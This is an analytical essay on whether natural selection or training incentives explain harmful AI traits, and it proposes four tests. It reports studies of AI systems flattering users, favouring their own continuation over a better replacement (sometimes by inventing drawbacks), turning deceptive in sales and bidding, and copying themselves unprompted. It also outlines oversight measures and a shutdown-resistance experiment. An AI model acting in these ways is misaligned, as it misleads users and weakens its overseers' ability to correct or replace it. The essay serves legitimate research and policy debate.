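| What to do | Change what OpenAI rewards and let testers' doubts stop a release | Test every candidate for flattery, and look for traits that the tests miss |

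The incentive version explains the managers' decision better because it includes what they knew and wanted. It can explain the flattery only as behavior that training rewarded, since OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged flattery and nobody there set out to produce it.

The selection version draws attention to the missing test. But this was selection of the kind breeders do, since OpenAI's staff chose which version of the model to copy. Neither account describes a rival that took customers from OpenAI, and the flattering model lasted only a few days. The flattery also came from retraining, not from the user trials that helped it reach the public.

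Hendrycks deserves credit for warning in 2023 that training on people's judgements could make models tell users what they want to hear. He listed this among the traits that might make an AI fitter, but he based the warning on rewards in training, so someone could have made the same prediction without using Darwinian theory.

OpenAI's remedies draw on both columns. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to add tests for flattery, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. Thinking about selection is useful here, because if most people pick the most flattering personality, their choices will spread flattery even while OpenAI trains against it. An economist who knew that people enjoy flattery would expect the same thing.

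## Predictions that could tell selection from incentives and design

Chatbots' flattery is hard to use as evidence for either side of the Darwinian argument, because both sides can say they predicted it. Hendrycks listed telling users what they want to hear among the traits that might make an AI fitter. His critics expect AI to flatter people because people decide which AI systems survive. Both predictions start from Lewontin's conditions, but Hendrycks expects AI to become selfish and deceptive, while his critics expect it to be obedient.

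### One framework, opposite forecasts

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and differ in fitness. But they compare AI to domesticated animals, whose breeders decide which animals reproduce. Many breeds of dog are meek because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. This breeding met Lewontin's definition of selection, but it produced the opposite of selfishness. They expect people to likewise weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

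Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar forecast, using an argument close to Drexler's. Heylighen argues that an AI system does not have to keep itself going, because data centre staff keep the power on, and that users favour whichever system is most useful to them. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive or sycophantic, and sees the danger in chatbots that encourage people's delusions.

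Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection acts on AI. He then expects results that, in their view, follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. The charge is fair where he reasons from animals such as lions, but less fair to his argument that competition will force companies to choose whatever keeps them in business.

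Their own forecast has a similar weakness. They point out that an army could breed AI for lethal attacks, and that this AI would still be domesticated in their sense. If the forecast is that AI will have whatever traits its breeders want, it cannot be proved wrong until someone specifies those traits.

Consider an AI agent that does everything its manager asks and takes over the work of ten employees. It fits the critics' forecast because it is obedient. It also fits Hendrycks's forecast, because he often counts an AI that leaves people jobless as selfish. To give either forecast a chance of failing, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on:

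- a behaviour, such as how often an agent lies to its own user when the lie would stop the user from cancelling a subscription;
- a population, such as the twenty most popular agents, weighted by use;
- a date, such as the end of 2029;
- who controls copying, since both sides expect trouble from AI that reproduces without supervision.

The critics would be wrong if lying had become clearly more common by that date, and Hendrycks would be wrong if it had become clearly rarer. But neither result would show that selection was responsible, because developers might have trained the agents to lie or to be honest. Four narrower predictions can help separate the causes.

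### Prediction 1: harmful traits spread through shifts in share

If selection among models spreads a harmful trait, the trait should become more common mainly because models that have it gain users from models that don't. If incentives and design spread it instead, most of the change should come from retraining. The Price equation can separate these two sources of change.

GPT-4o's flattery supports the rival forecast, because it came from retraining and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry expects developers to deal with deception the same way. He argues that deceptive models have low fitness because AI labs "invariably" retrain them. "Invariably" is too strong, since developers cannot correct deception they don't notice.

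*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which nobody could retrain the agents. All 20 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

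In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. The average agent in the second market began by writing 309 tokens a round, so it lost about 209 units each time and at that rate would go bankrupt in the fifth round. To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite its instructions with some variation. No agent knew the rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

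Averaged over ten runs, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined agents for mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, the agents ended up writing about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nobody had asked for wrong answers, but the surviving agents had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and a model that does not write out its working makes more mistakes.

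Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because rewriting tended to make the instructions more thorough, but the rise was not statistically significant. If this tendency was real, selection in the token market overcame it. In the market that fined mistakes, up to half of the improvement might have happened without selection.

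The family trees are also evidence of selection. In the token market, descendants of a single founding agent made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% when agents were removed at random.

This is good evidence that selection can spread a harmful trait that nobody wanted. The agents could not respond to incentives because they did not know what they were paying for. An economist who knew the payment rule might still have predicted short, careless answers. The experiment also guaranteed that selection would play a large role, because it ruled out retraining and had no customers who checked the answers and left.

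Even so, the result weakens the reassurance that Boudry and Friederich draw from domestication. They mention Darwin's "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without planning to, just by favouring certain animals, and potato breeders who have accidentally produced poisonous varieties. Companies that always pick the cheapest AI agent could spread carelessness in the same way.

Müller and colleagues object that no single breeder is in charge of open models, because users, hobbyists and rivals can all copy and modify them. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce one dominant type of AI. The second point is plausible for traits on which people's tastes differ. But nearly everyone wants fast, cheap answers, so a fault that comes with speed or low cost could spread even with many breeders.

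### Prediction 2: less careful developers gain ground

Hendrycks's scenario implies that developers who spend less on safety will take business from those who spend more. Boudry and Friederich's rival forecast is that customers, regulators and courts can make carelessness expensive. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

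An incentive account suggests a third possibility. If developers quickly copy each other's level of care, it will hardly predict which of them grow.

The comparison with airlines works best when AI harms the people who pay for it. Passengers have good reason to avoid a dangerous airline, but a company may profit when its AI writes misleading advertisements. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that regulators can list the main ways a reactor might fail, while AI has far more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works.

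Two events in late 2026 seem to favour careful developers. Anthropic, known for its published safety policy, went public on 19 November. The sale raised about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion when trading closed that day, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Five weeks earlier, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, had announced its bankruptcy. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its product, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026).

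Both cases are open to other readings. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because its models were among the most capable, whatever they thought of its safety policy. Nine months before the sale, the company had dropped its unconditional promise to pause training, so a supporter of Hendrycks could say that it prospered by becoming less strict. The share price is also an unstable measure. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026), but were about 45% above it on 4 December, according to a later Fortune article.

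Whether Character.AI failed depends on whether the unit is the company or the product. The company went bankrupt, but its platform did not close. In December 2026 Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. The market removed a company that had faced serious complaints, but its chatbots survived and changed owners. If products are the unit, any change in the chatbots' behavior under the new owner would be change within a lineage.

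Even without these complications, comparing two companies could not settle the question. Suppose care makes no difference and every developer has an even chance of doing well. In a quarter of pairs of one careful and one careless developer, the careful one will then succeed and the careless one fail. Anyone who chooses a pair after seeing the results can therefore find one that supports either side.

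A better test would start with several dozen companies of one kind, such as makers of companion chatbots. Researchers would rate how carefully each company guards against harm before knowing how it fared, for example by counting the staff who handle reports of harm. They would then track its users, funding and survival for some years. They would have to control for model quality, because a rich company can afford both better models and more safety staff. They would also need to record changes in how careful each company is, since a company that relaxes its rules and survives is evidence of adaptation, not selection.

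### Prediction 3: self-preservation grows with a history of selection

Animals avoid death because their ancestors did so for millions of generations. If AI acquires a drive to survive in the same way, the drive should be weak or absent in new lineages and grow stronger in lineages whose members have had to survive to leave copies.

Two rival forecasts don't depend on that history. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal gives a capable AI a reason to keep itself running. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." On this view, self-preservation should grow with capability. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, objects that the idea rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. The other forecast is based on imitation. A model trained on millions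 of stories about people and robots who fear death may produce similar behaviour whenever a prompt resembles such a story.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 invented decisions about software upgrades. Each model saw the test scores of an AI system already in use and of a proposed replacement that was slightly better on average. It then decided whether to switch, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the replacement. The paper's self-preservation rate is how often a model kept the existing system in the first role but installed the replacement in the second.

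The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% in 13 of the 23 models. It was highest when the replacement was better by less than two percentage points. When models played the existing system, they often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when they played the replacement.

These results do not fit a slow build-up over generations:

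- OpenAI's chat models went from 31.8% for GPT-5 to 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2.
- Qwen3-8B had a rate of 41.6% when it reasoned before answering and 85.6% when the researchers switched this reasoning off. Its weights, and therefore its ancestry, were the same both times.
- Describing the replacement as a continuation of the existing system lowered the rate, while describing the two as competitors raised it.

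Self-preservation rates had no simple link to capability in these results either. Mistral-Nemo scored 35% on a test of difficult science questions and Grok 4 scored 86%, but their self-preservation rates were almost the same. Sonnet 4.5 did nearly as well as Grok 4 on the science questions and had the lowest self-preservation rate of all.

However, the test may not measure self-preservation. The model may be arguing for whatever role it has been given, as a lawyer argues for a client, which would explain why it favours the replacement as readily as the existing system.

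*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a simulated world. Its agents attacked each other and hoarded resources without behavioural instructions, examples or further training. The paper attributes this to the models' original training, which it compares to genetic memory. When every agent survived but only some could reproduce, the attacks stopped. Both findings suggest that the models drew on what they had learned from human writing and adjusted to the situation, without needing many generations.

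None of this rules out a stronger drive for self-preservation in lineages that have to survive. Supporters and critics would need to agree on how many generations that drive should take to evolve. Boudry writes in one essay that a desire for self-preservation would need thousands of generations of blind selection, and in another that it might take millions of rounds. If he means millions, an experiment with a few hundred generations could not count against his claim.

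Researchers could still look for the beginnings of such a drive by adapting the arithmetic market. In a sealed computer environment, an operator could try to shut down several agents each round, and those that talked the operator out of it would be copied. In a comparison group, shutdowns would be random. After 100 rounds, both groups would face new kinds of shutdown request. If the first group resisted no more than the second, selection would have produced at most a few tricks that worked in one situation.

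### Prediction 4: competition produces deception nobody asked for

A Darwinian account should be most useful for traits that nobody intended, so unrequested deception is an important test. Under one rival forecast, deception will appear wherever training rewards its results, with or without competitors. Under the domestication forecast, developers and customers will notice and remove it.

El and Zou ran the best-known experiments on this question in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candid

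biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two messages about each item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

El and Zou then trained the model either to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, or to do that and also predict the audience's comments. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for false or harmful content.

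Training made the messages more persuasive, and harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The clearest case is Qwen's social media posts. After training with comments, they won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts).

Other results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Training on preferred pitches alone raised sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Training with comments produced the 14.0% rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of those runs the share was 2.54% both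 before and after training.

Llama's disinformation on social media fell after training, by 15% with one method and 29% with the other. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation again increased, by 18% on average, and so did populist language, by 19% on average. But disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

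Real people also preferred Llama's trained sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness carries over to humans. The comparisons did not measure how people would react after buying a phone case advertised as silicone and finding that it was made of another material.

The experiments in *Moloch's Bargain* involve a limited kind of selection, because training kept the preferred message and discarded the other. But no model lost users to another or was replaced by a better one. Each model changed through further training, so the change in its honesty belongs to the transmission term. The same model wrote both messages in each training contest, so a company with no competitors could get the same result by training on its customers' preferences. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training on an audience's approval can produce some deception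 that nobody asked for, but weak evidence that competition between companies does.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training an AI to get good deals for itself made it less honest, whichever side of the bargain it was on, even though the researchers had not rewarded deception. This study has a similar limit, because the change also happened within one model.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for contracts in 50 invented situations. Each agent knew its real abilities, but the client had to rely on what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When agents were allowed to deceive, this rewriting raised the share of contracts won by one model, Qwen3-Max, from 12% to 56%, while its bids became more deceptive.

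Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once most of a population uses it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it allowed each agent only one revision and no agent left copies or replaced another. The agents were also deceptive from the start. Even without explicit permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions.

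The arithmetic market had the real selection that these studies lack, but its agents gave wrong answers without trying to mislead anyone. An experiment could combine the two designs. Altered copies of successful bidding agents would replace those that ran out of money, while a comparison group would lose agents at random. In half of the runs, clients would check the work they received and refuse to rehire agents that had lied. These comparisons would show whether selection favours deception and whether checking is enough to stop it. They would also test the assumption behind Harris's result, that deceiving evaluators gives an AI an advantage.

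### The dispute in PNAS

In PNAS in July 2026, Boudry debated with Müller and colleagues over how soon anyone should act. Boudry's commentary held that AI remains domesticated and that the danger is further off than their paper, *Evolvable AI*, had suggested. Müller and colleagues replied by appealing to the precautionary principle. As the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment words it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that the agreement between their intuition and Hendrycks's should be alarming.

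Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that the principle tends to cover the dangers of a new technology but not the harms of doing without it. He gives the example of Denmark, the UK and other countries suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special caution.

Precaution can be a good reason to act before the evidence is available, but it does not make any of the four predictions more likely to be true. The intuition that Müller and colleagues share with Hendrycks adds little support either, because they had read his paper and cite it.

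Under the Rio wording, measures must also be cost-effective. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which probably meets that test. But the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reported that the team also wants centralized human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". That could end the publication of model weights, which would be a great loss to researchers and small companies. Such control therefore needs stronger evidence than the ban, which would burden few people.

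The dispute over deception is partly about what the word means. For Boudry, a moth's misleading wing patterns count as deceiving predators because they help the moth's genes spread. He says a language model has no such stake in its lies, so it only appears to deceive. On this definition, no amount of lying by today's models could support prediction 4.

His premise is also doubtful. If a chatbot's lies keep customers paying, its developer may run more copies of it and build the next model from it. A definition based on behaviour makes a fairer test. Ying and colleagues, for example, gave a separate model access to each bidder's real abilities and had it look for false claims.

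Researchers have reported AI systems copying themselves without being explicitly told to. Selection could later act on this ability, but the reports are not evidence that selection produced it.

Rana and Singh try to replace the argument over intuitions with thresholds an inspector could apply. Besides their five warning signs, they propose rules for releasing powerful agents. For instance, an agent should not be able to rent computers or deploy itself without supervision, and developers should be able to revoke every variant. Developers would also have to keep lineage records covering instructions, memories, tools, further training and the reward models that guided that training.

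These proposals are easier to enforce than a general warning about evolution, but most do not specify how faithfully a trait must persist, or how quickly copies must multiply, before a system counts as dangerous. One natural threshold is the point at which copies multiply faster than inspectors remove them. A regulator could estimate both rates in a contained test before allowing the system's release.

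Lineage records would also help test the predictions by showing which systems descend from which. The other data needed differ by prediction.

| Prediction | Rival forecasts | Evidence at the end of 2026 | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful traits spread mainly through shifts in share | Developers train the traits in or out | GPT-4o's flattery came from retraining. Selection sharply lowered accuracy in an artificial market without retraining | Each lineage's monthly share of use, and the same behavioural tests on every version |
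| 2. Less careful developers gain ground | Customers and courts punish carelessness, or developers copy each other's level of care | Anthropic's flotation and Character.AI's bankruptcy, both open to several readings | Ratings of care at dozens of similar companies, made before the results are known, then years of data on use, funding and closure |
| 3. Self-preservation grows with a lineage's history of selection | It grows with capability, or models imitate human writing | It appears in models with no history of having to survive, and varies widely with settings and wording | Lineages under shutdown pressure, compared with lineages that lose members at random |
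| 4. Competition produces deception nobody asked for | Training on approval or profit produces it without competitors, or people notice and remove it | Training on feedback increased deception in several experiments, with exceptions. None of them had selection among models | Competing agents that leave copies, a group with random removals, and clients who do or don't check claims |
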